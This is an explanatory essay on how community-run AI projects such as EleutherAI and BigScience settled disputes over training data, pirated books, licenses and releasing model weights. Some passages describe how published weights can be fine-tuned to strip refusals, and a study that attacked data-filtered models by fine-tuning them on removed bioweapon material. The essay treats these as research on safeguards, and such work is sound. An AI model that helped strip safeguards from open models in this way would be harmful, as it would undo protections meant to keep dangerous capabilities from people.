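# How community-run AI model projects decided disputes over data, licenses, refusals and release

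## The choices a model project must make, and ways to make them

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. It learns from an enormous body of writing, much of it copied from the web. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic build the best-known models, and their staff decide what goes into them and how they behave. Since 2020, nonprofits, universities, public laboratories and volunteers who met on chat servers have also built models. One of the earliest groups, EleutherAI, started in July 2020 to make a public copy of OpenAI's GPT-3, as Phang, Bradley and colleagues recount in *EleutherAI* (2022). Groups like it usually publish a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, so that anyone can run or alter it. Many of them have no manager who can settle disputes, so they have had to work out,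 often while already building, who decides what the model learns from and what it will do.

### From a forum archive to a published model

Suppose some volunteers want a model that helps people repair their homes, and the owner of an old repair forum offers them its archive of several million posts, written over twenty years. Most of the posts give patient advice about problems like leaking valves and cracked plaster, but the archive also contains slurs, long personal feuds, members' phone numbers, and a busy section on opening locks without the key.

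The volunteers will train their model in two stages. In pretraining, it learns language and facts from the archive and a large amount of other text. In post-training, which is mostly fine-tuning, a much smaller set of chosen examples shapes how it answers people. For *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 developers from 14 projects. They also include the period after release, when strangers reuse and alter the model, in its life cycle.

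Arguments start before any training, over which posts to leave out. The quickest filter is a list of banned words, which would remove slurs but also many posts about plumbing, where a nipple is a short threaded pipe and a ballcock is the valve in a toilet tank. A classifier, a second program that scores each post for abusiveness, would make fewer of these mistakes but might remove an electrician's rude but important warning about a live wire. Reading by hand would avoid both problems but is too slow for millions of posts. The volunteers may also disagree about what the filter is for. Some will want to remove abuse because models repeat what they learn, and phone numbers because nobody consented to their use. Others will answer that a model trained without insults will be poor at recognizing them, and that every filter reflects its author's idea of decent speech.

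A mistake here is hard to correct, because removing a post from the dataset does not change a model already trained on it, and the group would have to train the model again. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023) reports that training StarCoderBase, a model that writes computer code, took 320,256 hours of graphics-processor time.

A project must also choose a license, which sets out what others may legally do with the model. A permissive license such as Apache 2.0 allows almost anything. A Responsible AI License, or RAIL, also lets people use and share the model freely but bans listed purposes, which here might include burglary and stalking. The list records which uses the makers do not support and gives them legal grounds to object. But a license is unlikely to stop a burglar, and a volunteer group can rarely afford to take anyone to court. Cautious,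 honest users, such as a college that trains locksmiths, may also stay away because they cannot tell whether the ban covers them. Linåker and colleagues describe complaints of "openwashing" against developers who attach restrictive licenses and still call their models open source.

After pretraining, the home-repair model can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions. So the volunteers write sample questions with good answers and train it on those. They may also have people compare the model's answers and train it toward the ones people prefer. One of the sample questions will be how to open a lock when you have lost the key. The sample answer could give the full method, ask first whose door it is, or refuse. A few thousand samples can determine how a model trained on billions of words usually answers, so each person who writes them has a great deal of influence.

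The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) favors this stage for public input. It argues that nobody can comment meaningfully on the bulk of pretraining text, whereas choosing values is a normative problem that calls for many people's views. The claim about pretraining text seems too hasty. People cannot review several million posts, but they can debate the list of banned words, or whether to take the archive at all.

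The group must also decide whether to release the model, and in what form. It can keep the model private, post the weights for everyone, or choose something in between, such as a website where people can put questions to the model or a download for vetted researchers. The most important difference is whether the group can reverse its decision. It can shut down a website, but it cannot recall weights that people have already copied. Anyone with a copy can also fine-tune the model to remove its refusals, so publishing the weights weakens whatever the group decided about refusals.

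Most habits of open-source decision-making come from software, where bad decisions are easier to reverse. In *Consensus-based Democracy*, part of his handbook Producing OSS on running free-software projects, Karl Fogel points out that programmers keep past versions of their code and can undo most decisions, so they can often act first and discuss afterward. He makes an exception for irrevocable acts such as putting out a press release, and publishing a model's weights is irrevocable in the same way.

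### Ways of deciding

In the simplest arrangement, which some volunteers call do-ocracy, whoever does the work decides. For example, the person who writes the script that filters the archive picks the banned words. Others can comment, but the script's author decides unless somebody else does the job instead. MEDLab's *Do-ocracy*, an entry in a collection of governance methods, says the practice saves the effort of formal procedure and keeps authority close to the problem, but warns that it gives the most authority to the people with the most free time. Do-ocracy can also develop gradually, without the group noticing. Leaders of open AI communities told Ding, Akiki and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Openness Beyond Open Access*, that steady work on a project could turn a member into its de facto owner.

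In a consensus process, everyone who turns up has a voice, and the group weighs objections by their content. Fogel defines consensus as an agreement "that everyone is willing to live with." The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, has long worked this way, as Resnick (2014) explains in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*. The chair of a working group asks who cannot live with a proposal, and why, which draws out fewer and better objections than asking who likes it. The group must then answer each objection, though it need not give in. If someone is still unhappy, the chair may declare "rough consensus," provided the group has truly considered the point. This is weaker than unanimity, but it requires the group to have addressed all major objections. A hundred people in favor and five against might fall short if nobody has answered the five.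 An objector who gives up from exhaustion has not agreed, and the objection still needs an answer. The chair makes the final decision, subject to appeal.

Consensus rules vary in strictness. Under lazy consensus, silence counts as assent. Apache, the software foundation behind the Apache 2.0 license, says many of its projects use this method for routine, reversible decisions, but releasing a model is hardly either. In Apache's formal consensus votes, a single committee member can block a proposal by voting −1.

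A steering committee is a small standing body that settles disputes the wider membership cannot resolve in the working groups, where everyone may argue. A lot depends on who sits on it. In BigCode, a collaboration on code-writing models, the committee's two leaders came from the two companies that supplied the computers.

When a project has thousands of small judgments to make, a few people can write guidelines and many reviewers can apply them, one post at a time. Our repair volunteers, for example, might write "Delete abuse, but keep a rude post if it contains safety advice." Reviewers have some say on each post, and more in borderline cases, since no rule covers everything. The people who write the guidelines and whoever decides what to do with the results have the final say. SpeakLeash, a Polish foundation, collected more than 60,000 survey responses on toxic text from its community,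 while its founders kept the critical decisions about training, as Linåker and colleagues report.

Aggregated rankings combine many opinions into one order by arithmetic. Suppose nine reviewers rank three answers to the lock question: A gives the full method, B asks whose door it is, and C refuses. Four reviewers rank them A, B, C. Three rank them C, B, A, and two rank them B, C, A. If the group counts only first places, A wins with four. If it gives two points for a first place and one for a second, B wins with 11 points, against 8 each for A and C. The reviewers' rankings are the same in both counts, so the person who chooses the formula determines whether A or B wins.

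Fogel treats a vote as a last resort because it ends discussion, and with it the chance that someone finds a solution everyone likes. Where a vote is unavoidable, he suggests approval voting, in which each person may back as many options as they like. Voters make the final decision, but only among options that somebody else wrote. The project must also decide who can vote. In software, Fogel gives the vote to those with permission to change the code directly, but a model project has no equally obvious electorate. It might include the people who wrote the forum posts or the people who will use the model. A project can poll a wider public, though its developers then choose whether to treat the result as binding. It can also use a questionnaire instead of a ballot. The BigScience workshop adopted its ethical charter that way, which reached members with no time for debate but left less room for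 nuance, as Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues acknowledge in *BigScience* (2022).

An opt-out lets people outside the project ask for their data to be removed. For example, a forum member who finds her posts in the dataset can ask the volunteers to delete them. If the volunteers keep their promise to do so, she decides whether her own posts stay in the dataset, but she has no say in the project's other decisions. She also has to know that the dataset exists, and her request doesn't change models already trained on it.

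Anyone who dislikes the outcome can also fork the project, which means leaving with a copy and changing it. Fogel argues in Producing OSS's *Social and Political Infrastructure* that in software the possibility of a fork matters more than actual forks, which are very rare, because leaders compromise when their followers could leave with a copy of everything. Models seem to work differently. A developer at Meta told Linåker and colleagues of some 60,000 altered and re-uploaded versions of the company's Llama models. Fine-tuning a finished model is cheap, and one person can do it without persuading a community to follow. A fork lets that person decide what their copy refuses, but gives them much less control over its data and license. Restoring posts that a filter removed would require the original archive and the money to pretrain again, and the license conditions still apply to the copy.

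### Who stands behind a project

The same procedure can work quite differently depending on who pays for the computers and employs the people.

A volunteer collective has few or no employees and is sometimes not a legal entity. In 2022, EleutherAI had no formal membership, and people belonged if they said they did. In such a group, the people who do the work and those who can find computing time hold the power. A staffed nonprofit usually has a board, and its employees make the decisions, though they may consult widely with outsiders. EleutherAI later moved toward this structure. One of its developers told Linåker and colleagues that on its two main software libraries "we are the decision makers," although the team values outside input.

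In a public research consortium, universities and laboratories divide the work under a grant. OpenGPT-X brought together ten German organizations, including research centers and companies, each with tasks set out in the grant agreement. Much of the argument over who makes which decisions happens before such a project begins, among the people who draft the agreement.

A project hosted by a company invites volunteers in and runs on the company's machines, staff or website. Linåker and colleagues found that the sponsor typically has a big influence and sometimes the final say. Such a project still differs from a company's own model, such as Llama. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) compares open projects and reports that Meta makes the decisions about Llama, with no public forum.

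These types overlap. Ding and colleagues studied three communities made up largely of volunteers, and in two of them the host institution had hired people who managed the money and kept the work moving during office hours. A project that describes itself as volunteer-run may therefore depend on paid staff to meet its deadlines.

### What the projects left in writing

The evidence about these decisions comes from research papers and their appendices, reviewer guidelines, license texts, charters, governance documents, and issue threads, which are public discussions attached to a piece of code or a dataset. A paper is good evidence of the final choice and the reasons its makers gave. An issue thread preserves dated objections in the objectors' own words. A license shows exactly what it bans, but not whether anyone enforced the ban.

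Written procedures need the most caution, because members may not follow them. *A grounded theory of Community Package Maintenance Organizations* (2021) found that one software group had copied its rule on lazy consensus word for word from a template, and it was unclear whether members often followed it. Statements of values can be too vague to settle a dispute. The BigScience charter, reprinted in *Stronger Together* (2023), promises an open release "taking into account the risks derived from the use of the model," which both sides of a dispute over release could quote.

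Much discussion also took place in channels that outsiders could not read. Phang and colleagues note that BigScience used an invitation-only Slack and that LAION, a group that builds image datasets, did much of its research on a private server, while nearly all of EleutherAI's channels were open. They were EleutherAI members arguing for their own way of working, but who could read which channel is a matter of fact.

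Even where participants wrote at length, they probably left out much of the conflict. In *Contexts of scientific discourse*, the sociologists Nigel Gilbert and Michael Mulkay compared biochemists' papers with interviews about the same work. One researcher's paper presented a new way to measure a quantity and gave no hint that anyone had questioned the earlier figures. When an interviewer asked whether people had doubted them, he replied, "You bet there were," and added that some denied the underlying effect existed. Gilbert and Mulkay examined only two papers closely and called for more evidence before generalizing, but the same pattern appears in AI projects. In their own paper, the BigScience organizers mention trade-offs they could have negotiated better. A developer from EleutherAI, looking back in an interview, said that committee rule there was "not a great way to govern a research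 project." When a paper has many authors, they have an extra reason to be tactful, since all of them must be willing to sign it.

People who left unhappy are also less likely to write anything. BigScience registered more than 1,200 participants, but 24, about 2 percent, answered its closing survey. None of the 24 ruled out joining a follow-up project, and they were most likely friendlier to the project than those who didn't answer. Such gaps are easy to overlook because the record that remains shows no obvious problem. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) warns that a dataset with poorly documented choices may at first look more objective than one whose makers explained their choices.

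The record has larger gaps for some of the four disputes than for others. Linåker and colleagues found it striking that, apart from copyright and data licensing, the developers they questioned said little about responsible practice and safety. This may be partly because the questions were about collaboration, but it suggests that disputes over what a model should refuse are less well documented than disputes over data and licenses.

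## EleutherAI: what to leave out of the Pile, and whether to release

EleutherAI started as something of a joke. On July 3, 2020, on a chat server for machine-learning enthusiasts, Connor Leahy suggested they "give OpenAI a run for their money," and Leo Gao replied, "this but unironically," according to EleutherAI's *FAQ*. Leahy, Gao and Sid Black then opened their own server on Discord, a chat platform. They wanted to copy GPT-3, but OpenAI had not published the model's weights or training data, so they needed to assemble an enormous amount of text themselves.

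By the end of the year the group had assembled the Pile, about 886 gigabytes of mostly English writing from 22 sources. The sources listed in *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2020) include web pages, medical papers, patents, court opinions, film subtitles and the emails of the bankrupt energy company Enron. Most accounts of how the group chose these sources come from the people who chose them. Outsiders took an interest later, mainly in the books in the dataset.

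### Who could speak and who decided

Anyone with an internet connection could join the server. Phang and colleagues describe some channels for general discussion, others for coordinating projects, and a few private ones for administration and moderation. Members talked mostly in writing, so newcomers could search past arguments before raising an issue. A project began when someone wanted to answer a question or build something. That person usually ran early experiments alone, then recruited volunteers and asked for some of the group's computing time. Phang and colleagues mention no vote at any stage.

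EleutherAI was run by the people who did the work, with named leaders. Its FAQ called the structure "flat", but the same answer told newcomers that each project had a leader and core contributors, whom they should speak to first. Leahy had set the general direction, Stella Biderman coordinated, Gao led the work on the Pile and Black led model training. VentureBeat reported in early 2021 that ten people, including the three founders, had curated the dataset.

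In 2022, Phang and colleagues believed that EleutherAI was the only major AI lab that worked mainly in public. They contrasted it with BigScience, which used a closed Slack, and LAION, which had both private and public Discord servers but relied heavily on private threads on the public one.

EleutherAI was clearly the most open of the three in how much an outsider could read. But someone who followed every EleutherAI channel for a year still had no recognized way to overrule the person doing the work. The group welcomed beginners mainly to "lurk," because it saw itself as a place for research and did not want to teach the basics. BigScience was harder to join, but it decided by consensus, so its members had a more formal say.

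### Three sources that stayed out

The group's general policy was to keep troubling text and describe it. Gao and colleagues thought data suitable for one use might be unsuitable for another, so they preferred to "document rather than eliminate" problems. They measured the profanity in each source and recorded which words tended to appear near terms for gender, religion and race. Anyone training a model could then leave out the parts they didn't want.

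They also doubted that filtering was the right way to keep a model from being bigoted. A person can read something racist without becoming racist, they argued, and future models should be able to do the same. Leahy told VentureBeat that models should "learn all that can be learned about evil" and use that knowledge to fight it. But Gao and colleagues conceded that models couldn't do this yet, so they had made some editorial decisions.

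EleutherAI explained three of its decisions to leave data out of the Pile in an appendix. It left out the Congressional Record, the official record of debates in the US Congress since 1800, because it found a large amount of "extremely racist content" in it. It left out fan fiction, stories fans write about existing characters, because other sources were easier to get, although hundreds of gigabytes of fan fiction were online and short fiction was rare in training data.

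The remaining case was Literotica, a website of erotic stories, which the group had scraped and processed but decided to leave out. Gao and colleagues wrote that without fan fiction, it would have been the Pile's only short fiction, which would probably have skewed the models. They also said that it needed more careful study than they had given the other sources, and that it contained a lot of stereotyping, including racial fetishes.

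Some of these decisions affected others. The group skipped fan fiction for convenience, but without it, Literotica would have been the only kind of short story in the Pile, which became a reason to drop Literotica too. The group also didn't apply one standard to everything. It kept a large collection of books from before 1919, some of which surely share the congressmen's prejudices.

At least one contributor objected to the exclusions. In 2021 Alan D. Thompson, who writes about AI, copied some of his comments from Hacker News without naming him, but he was almost certainly Shawn Presser, an independent researcher and one of the Pile paper's twelve authors. He had argued strongly for including Literotica, and thought it "totally lame" when the others dropped it. He was just as dismissive about the Congressional Record, though he admitted that he hadn't known what it was.

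Then a woman who had worked on the decision explained it to him in a private message. She wrote that Black people were slaves for half of the country's history and couldn't vote for about three-quarters of it. If modern readers didn't find much of the Record extremely racist, she added, that would mostly reflect badly on them. The group had only looked at the Record because it was including a similar document from the European Parliament. After a few minutes he came to agree that a model should not contain such material by default. In the comments Thompson copied, he did not say that he had changed his mind about Literotica.

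This is a rare account from someone who argued, lost and was partly persuaded afterward. He had contributed to the Pile but wrote that "they" decided to drop Literotica, which suggests that a smaller group made the choice. He mentions no vote or appeal. The explanation that convinced him was in a private message, which he published without asking her, so some of the important reasoning was private even on this unusually open server. His memory for numbers was less reliable, as he thought the Record, at somewhere between 1 and 15 gigabytes, would have been a significant part of the Pile, when even 15 gigabytes would have been less than 2 percent.

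EleutherAI dropped Literotica from the Pile, but when he wrote, people could still download the scraped archive from The Eye, the volunteer archiving group that also distributed the Pile.

Smaller decisions went much the same way. The group rejected logs of Discord conversations because users might not expect to find their chats in a public dataset and collecting them would probably break Discord's rules. The founders had ruled out 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse, in the server's first days, after discussing it in chat for a few minutes.

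### The books that went in

Presser also supplied Books3, the Pile's most disputed source. He told WIRED, in *The Battle Over Books3 Could Change AI Forever* (2023), that he suspected OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on pirated books and that he wanted everyone else to have something similar. He found that The Eye was hosting books from Bibliotik, a private file-sharing site, and in about a week he converted some 196,000 of them into plain text. They included works by Stephen King, Margaret Atwood and Zadie Smith. He named the collection after two book datasets that OpenAI had mentioned but never published, and The Eye put it online in October 2020.

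Books3 made up about 12 percent of the Pile. Gao and colleagues included it because long books help a model learn to follow a long text and tell a coherent story.

In *Onboarding*, an early EleutherAI planning document, members also listed Library Genesis, a much larger pirate library, among the data they wanted, and wondered how to fetch it "without inviting legal trouble." A commenter in the Hacker News thread *Books in .txt format for AI training purposes* raised a more practical objection, that most of its files were scans and software for converting scans to text made too many errors.

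Other readers of that thread raised the copyright problem. One compared the project to sneaking into a theater and holding the door open for others. Another said they had compiled a similar collection but would never have distributed it. A language researcher explained that local law let scholars use copyrighted books without the publishers' permission, but not share the full texts with the public, as Presser was doing.

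Presser answered technical questions patiently. He also said he had spent almost an hour warning The Eye about what might happen, and that the man he spoke to said he was not controlled by fear. Readers who opened the file that was supposed to explain how to request a takedown instead found a ten-minute video of a choir miming masturbation.

Gao and colleagues, for their part, were frank about where the books came from. Biderman wrote most of their analysis of consent and copyright, which sorts the Pile's sources by three tests:

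- Is the text public, meaning free and easy to find online?
- Did the group obtain and use it within the terms of service of the website that hosted it?
- Did the authors agree to such use, or could they reasonably have expected it?

EleutherAI counted unclear consent as no consent. In its table, 12 of the 22 sources passed all three tests, and those 12 contained a little over a third of the text. Books3 was not one of them. The group said it had followed the host's terms for Books3 but called this "somewhat misleading" because the host had no right to post the books.

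Five sources failed both the terms-of-service test and the consent test. Gao and colleagues argued that including them in the Pile added little harm because the material was already circulating widely and the processing made particular files hard to identify. This is a weak defense of using Books3. An author isn't better off because her book is hard to find in a dataset, and the Pile brought the collection to a much larger audience, including Meta and Bloomberg, which both trained models on it.

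EleutherAI relied on fair use, the American doctrine that permits some uses of copyrighted work without the owner's permission. It argued that its work was noncommercial, and that it was transformative because nobody would read a training file instead of the book. It had copied whole works, but argued that models need them to learn how distant parts of a text relate. People in countries with stricter laws could rebuild the Pile without the sources they weren't allowed to use.

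EleutherAI was too confident in writing that noncommercial use is "preemptively fair use," citing a 1984 Supreme Court case about people who taped television at home. That case created only a presumption, which a copyright owner can overcome. The argument is also stronger for training a model than for distributing the books, and EleutherAI was doing both. A US judge drew a similar distinction in 2025, in a lawsuit over books that Anthropic had taken from Books3 and pirate libraries. He ruled that training on the books was legal but pirating them was not, according to 404 Media's *Judge Rules Training AI on Authors' Books Is Legal*. This was one judge's ruling about a different organization, but as far as it applies, it supports only part of EleutherAI's position.

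When EleutherAI made the Pile, it cared about consent enough to document it, but not enough to give up a good source. It kept the pirated books in Books3 because they were useful, yet left out the Congressional Record, which anyone was free to copy, because of what the speeches contained.

### The argument for publishing the weights

EleutherAI built the Pile to train models. In 2021 the group released GPT-Neo, in versions with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters (individual weights), and GPT-J, with 6 billion. GPT-NeoX-20B followed in early 2022. Each was among the largest models of its kind that anyone could download.

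In a 2021 blog post, *Why Release a Large Language Model?*, EleutherAI wrote that its members had discussed the risks at length and were "by now quite certain" that releasing a model like GPT-3 would do more good than harm. It added that a short post could not cover every member's beliefs. It did not say how many members disagreed, or whether they could have stopped a release.

By then, refusing to release the model would have meant breaking a promise to the company that supplied the group's computers. Some months earlier, CoreWeave, a cryptocurrency miner that also rented out computers, had offered the group free hardware in return for an open GPT-3-like model that its customers could use. Leahy told VentureBeat that no money would change hands. The group had wanted to publish from its first day, so the deal doesn't make its reasons insincere.

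The post starts by arguing that some safety research requires access to a large model's weights, especially interpretability, the attempt to understand what happens inside a model. Small models are no substitute because some abilities appear only in large ones. EleutherAI wanted people without much money to be able to do this work before models became truly dangerous. It was confident that models of GPT-3's size weren't a threat to the world, since GPT-3 already existed and nothing terrible had happened.

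The argument that research requires access to models has held up fairly well. EleutherAI went on to publish Pythia, a set of models released with snapshots from their training and the order of their training data, so that outsiders could study how a model changes as it learns. But a group can give researchers access without releasing the weights to everyone. EleutherAI's best reply is probably that somebody would have to decide who counts as a researcher, and that students and hobbyists, who largely made up EleutherAI itself, would be the first to lose out. The claim about GPT-3's safety is weaker. OpenAI ran GPT-3 on its own machines and could cut off a user at any time, so GPT-3's record is weaker evidence about a model that nobody can recall.

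The post's one limit was that EleutherAI would not release a model with one quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what such a system might be capable of. That is about 5,700 times the size of GPT-3 and 50,000 times the size of GPT-NeoX-20B. In the early planning document, members had estimated that a model this big would need 324 terabytes of compressed text, more than 300 times as much as the whole Pile. The limit therefore had no practical effect on any model the group was likely to build. Size has also turned out to be a poor measure of danger, since many later models are much smaller than GPT-3 and far more capable. A promise to test for particular dangerous abilities, and to name who would judge the results, would have been a more meaningful commitment.

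EleutherAI's next argument was that secrecy came too late. It claimed that more than 99 percent of the damage from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI published its paper, which showed that simply making a known design bigger would work. Other organizations could now build the same thing, and the post listed six models from companies and laboratories already doing so. EleutherAI also expected the most dangerous 1 percent of actors to cause more than 99 percent of the harm. It argued that since nobody could keep the technology from those actors, it was better to let everyone else study it.

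The prediction about other organizations was correct, and many of them soon published weights too. The claim that "just about anyone" could build such a model was an exaggeration, since EleutherAI relied on donated hardware from Google and CoreWeave, and its largest released model was only about a ninth the size of GPT-3. Both 99 percent figures look like guesses, as the post gives no data for them.

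A lot depends on the second guess, because a free download mostly helps people who can't afford to train their own model. Release changes little if a few rich and determined actors do nearly all the harm, but it matters more if many people with small budgets can also do harm. In 2022, a YouTuber who could never have afforded to train GPT-J himself fine-tuned it on posts from 4chan, the forum EleutherAI's founders had kept out of their own training data, and let the resulting model post there. The harm was small compared with the harms discussed in the post, but the case shows that excluding data does little once the weights are public, because others can fine-tune the model on it.

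EleutherAI argued that delaying release would not protect public debate from machine-written propaganda, because troll farms were already cheap and society would have to get used to language models, which it called a kind of "Photoshop for text." It considered hiding the tool to be security through obscurity, the discredited practice of relying on an attacker's ignorance. It also argued that companies that put their models behind a paid interface were mostly making a show of safety.

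The analogy with computer security is limited. Publishing a software flaw helps because the maker can fix it and users can install the fix, but there is no similar fix for readers who believe false things. Still, a delay by one volunteer group would have provided very little extra time, and it isn't obvious what anyone would have done with it.

Leahy later favored more restraint. He co-founded Conjecture, an AI safety company, in 2022, and in 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. His support for a pause is consistent with the post, which defended releasing models of GPT-3's size and warned that later ones might be dangerous. But it suggests that he would no longer set the limit at a quadrillion parameters.

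### How Books3 came down

Books3 stayed in the Pile for a little under three years. In 2023 Rights Alliance, a small Danish anti-piracy group, spent a week searching the collection and found at least 150 works by authors it represented. It sent takedown notices under US copyright law to the sites that hosted the data. The Eye and Academic Torrents, a site for sharing research data, removed their copies, but others stayed in circulation.

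Rights Alliance, a Danish group, also contacted EleutherAI. Gizmodo, which got no answer from EleutherAI, reported the group's claim that EleutherAI had "denied responsibility" for Books3 and pointed to The Eye. No known account describes EleutherAI's members debating whether to withdraw the books. Rights Alliance and The Eye seem to have settled the matter between them, with little involvement from EleutherAI, which had originally chosen to include the books.

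EleutherAI had become a registered nonprofit in early 2023, which gave unhappy authors an organization to sue. Knowing Machines' *Huckabee v. Meta* recounts that Mike Huckabee, a former governor of Arkansas, and several religious writers sued EleutherAI, Meta, Microsoft and Bloomberg that October. EleutherAI's openness about its sources made such claims easier to bring. Everyone WIRED spoke to agreed that the scrutiny was making the big companies more secretive. Meta had disclosed that it used Books3 for the first Llama model, but it said little about the data for later versions.

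Presser told WIRED that he and the others had almost decided against publishing because of copyright. He still thought they had been right to publish, arguing that without collections like Books3, only billion-dollar companies could build large language models. But he now thought people should be able to say "don't use my stuff," and he had been in contact with a company that helps artists keep their work out of training data.

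### A dataset with permission

One way to test Presser's claim is to build a good model without pirated books. EleutherAI and its partners tried this in 2025 with the Common Pile, 8 terabytes of public domain and openly licensed text.

EleutherAI's *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) reports that, to decide what counted as open, the team consulted legal experts and adopted the definition used by the Open Knowledge Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes free access to information. Under that definition, anyone must be able to use, change and share a work for any purpose. This allows permissive licenses and "share-alike" licenses, which require people to publish their changed versions on the same terms. It rules out licenses that forbid commercial use.

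The team used the dataset to train two 7-billion-parameter models called Comma, one on 1 trillion tokens (pieces of words) and the other on 2 trillion. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) report that both performed about as well as models trained on unlicensed text with similar amounts of computing, such as the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 1 and Llama 2. This is good evidence against Presser's prediction, at least for small models. Both Comma models were far weaker than the best models of 2025, which were trained on many times as much text, and a project may run out of openly licensed text before it can match them.

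The license rule is much stricter about consent than the Pile was, but it leaves two older problems unsolved. Somebody who put an open license on an essay in 2010 agreed to let others reuse it, but almost certainly wasn't thinking about language models. A license also doesn't show whether a text is fit to train on. The Congressional Record, including its racist speeches, would pass because it is a US government publication. The team therefore still had to make editorial decisions, in which the writers whose work it used had no direct part.

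### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

The same year, EleutherAI reversed part of its argument about filtering. In 2020 Gao and colleagues had called changing the training data an "unproductive" way to deal with a model's bad output. But safeguards added after training rarely last once the weights are public, so researchers from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and other organizations wanted to know whether a model that had never learned something dangerous would be harder to misuse.

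In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without text related to biological weapons. They used a list of technical terms to flag suspicious documents and a classifier to choose which of those to remove. They then attacked the finished models by fine-tuning them on the missing material. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times what earlier safeguards could withstand, and were no worse at unrelated tasks. The method has a serious gap, though, because a filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied in its prompt, for instance through a search tool.

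These results don't fully contradict the earlier view of Gao and colleagues, who were writing mainly about attitudes. A model may need to have seen racist text to recognize it, but very few users need a model that knows how to make a pathogen more dangerous, although some of them are biologists with good reasons. The 2021 post treated release as a choice between publishing a model and withholding it. The study offers a third option, which is to publish the weights of a model that lacks some of the most dangerous knowledge.

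This made the choice of what to remove more important. The researchers running the study made that choice, as Gao's team had for the Pile. The biggest difference was that they now had a government institute as a partner. The topic was also less open to dispute, since far more people would agree to filter out text about bioweapons than erotic fiction.

In late November 2026, EleutherAI listed 15 full- and part-time staff, who worked with about a dozen regular volunteers and outside collaborators. It builds open datasets and tools, studies how models learn, and develops safeguards that survive fine-tuning of open-weight models. With FAR.AI, another safety nonprofit, it runs a program to make such models safer through pretraining. Its stated mission still includes the belief that decisions about AI should not be restricted to the employees of a few companies.

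The Discord server remains public, and EleutherAI says employees and volunteers mix there with little distinction. EleutherAI asks people still learning about AI research to mostly observe. Someone with the right skills can join a project and help decide what goes into a dataset, but EleutherAI describes no procedure for people who have an opinion about the data and no research to contribute.

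## BigScience: consensus, a charter and a restricted license

BigScience was an international research workshop that ran from May 2021 to mid-2022 and trained BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, about as many as GPT-3. Around the end of 2020, Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets, started talking with the two public bodies behind the French supercomputer Jean Zay about how AI research could use its nearly 2,700 graphics processors. According to Akiki and colleagues, they settled on a very large language model because companies were training most such models in private, with no oversight from other researchers or from the people the models were most likely to harm.

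Nearly every account of how BigScience made decisions comes from its organizers, several of whom worked for Hugging Face. The organizers are frank about some of their difficulties but rarely say who disagreed with whom.

### Consensus with a deadline

The workshop started with 10 working groups and ended with 30, covering subjects such as privacy, data sourcing, model design and the project's carbon footprint. Each group had a few chairs, who held biweekly calls, and members could join several groups or start a new one. Unlike EleutherAI, which had no formal membership, BigScience registered its participants and invited them to Hugging Face's company Slack, where they could read the channels of the groups they had joined. They could also read most of the working documents in a shared online folder, and much of the arguing took place in comment threads on those documents.

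BigScience aimed to decide by consensus, which Jernite, Pistilli and Muñoz Ferrandis (2022), in *Social Context of LLMs*, define as "continuing conversations until all major objections have been addressed." The Internet Engineering Task Force has a similar rule, although BigScience's organizers mention no way to appeal. BigScience's rule also gave some members more say than others. According to Akiki and colleagues, a group had to deal with concerns from people who had relevant expertise or were directly affected by the decision.

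Decisions that involved several groups, such as the timetable for the whole project, sometimes took more work. Chairs and available members discussed them on video calls, on Slack and in the comment threads, which helped them keep track of who still disagreed. They usually continued until they reached consensus, but in a few cases they asked another core organizer to decide.

This fallback was gentler than a veto, because the people who were stuck had to ask for it. But members do not seem to have elected the core organizers. Ding and colleagues found that people in communities like BigScience typically became leaders when an existing leader invited them or when they took charge of a central piece of work. Jernite and colleagues do not name the decisions that went to an organizer, so it is hard to tell whether the organizers tended to favor one side.

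BigScience's time on Jean Zay set a date by which the training data had to be ready, so discussion could not continue indefinitely. Akiki and colleagues write that the project should have worked out how to govern data before looking for sources, and found the sources before preparing the text. Instead, the groups did as much as they could at the same time, "with more or less success." A deadline also weakens consensus, because an objector can hold up a decision only as long as everyone else can wait, and BigScience had less time to wait as the date approached.

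When consensus was too slow for a deadline, Hugging Face often solved the problem with its own resources. Two of its employees, one full-time, worked as program managers. Akiki and colleagues admit it is "far from certain" that BigScience would have achieved what it did without such help. None of the organizers describes the company overruling volunteers, though people who step in to finish late work usually settle many of its details too.

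The organizers considered turning BigScience into a legal entity that could raise money and hire people, but decided against it, mainly because it would have taken too long. Staying informal also let people from industry join without formal approval from their managers. But BigScience could not pay its contributors, and companies with cautious legal departments found it harder to take part. BigScience also had no organization that could go to court, which mattered later for its license.

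Akiki and colleagues could trace contributions to the published work from 365 of the roughly 1,200 people who registered, or about 30 percent. Many of the rest probably just read along, which community leaders told Ding and colleagues was common and nothing to be ashamed of. Some may also have shaped decisions without leaving a record, for example by raising an objection on a call.

The closing survey drew only 24 answers, so it is weak evidence of what participants thought. Respondents rated communication within their groups very highly and communication between groups much lower. Some disliked the dominance of English, or said that latecomers struggled to navigate the many channels. When asked what the project should do differently, most wanted slightly more steering, a chance to join earlier, and more funding.

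Poor contact between groups was a problem for consensus because the organizers relied on the chairs to tell people in other groups when a decision concerned them. If a chair forgot or a message got lost among the channels, people who would have objected never had the chance, and the decision could still look like consensus.

### Writing the charter

The ethical charter was meant to set out values all members could commit to, and to serve as a basis for later documents such as the license. Members first collected shared values in a common document, then spent months alternating biweekly meetings with written comments on Slack and in the draft. Akiki and colleagues say that emotions came into play when people had to define what they cared about, and that getting members to participate took a lot of effort. More joined in once there was a first draft to react to. Experts in applied ethics and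 law made the final revision.

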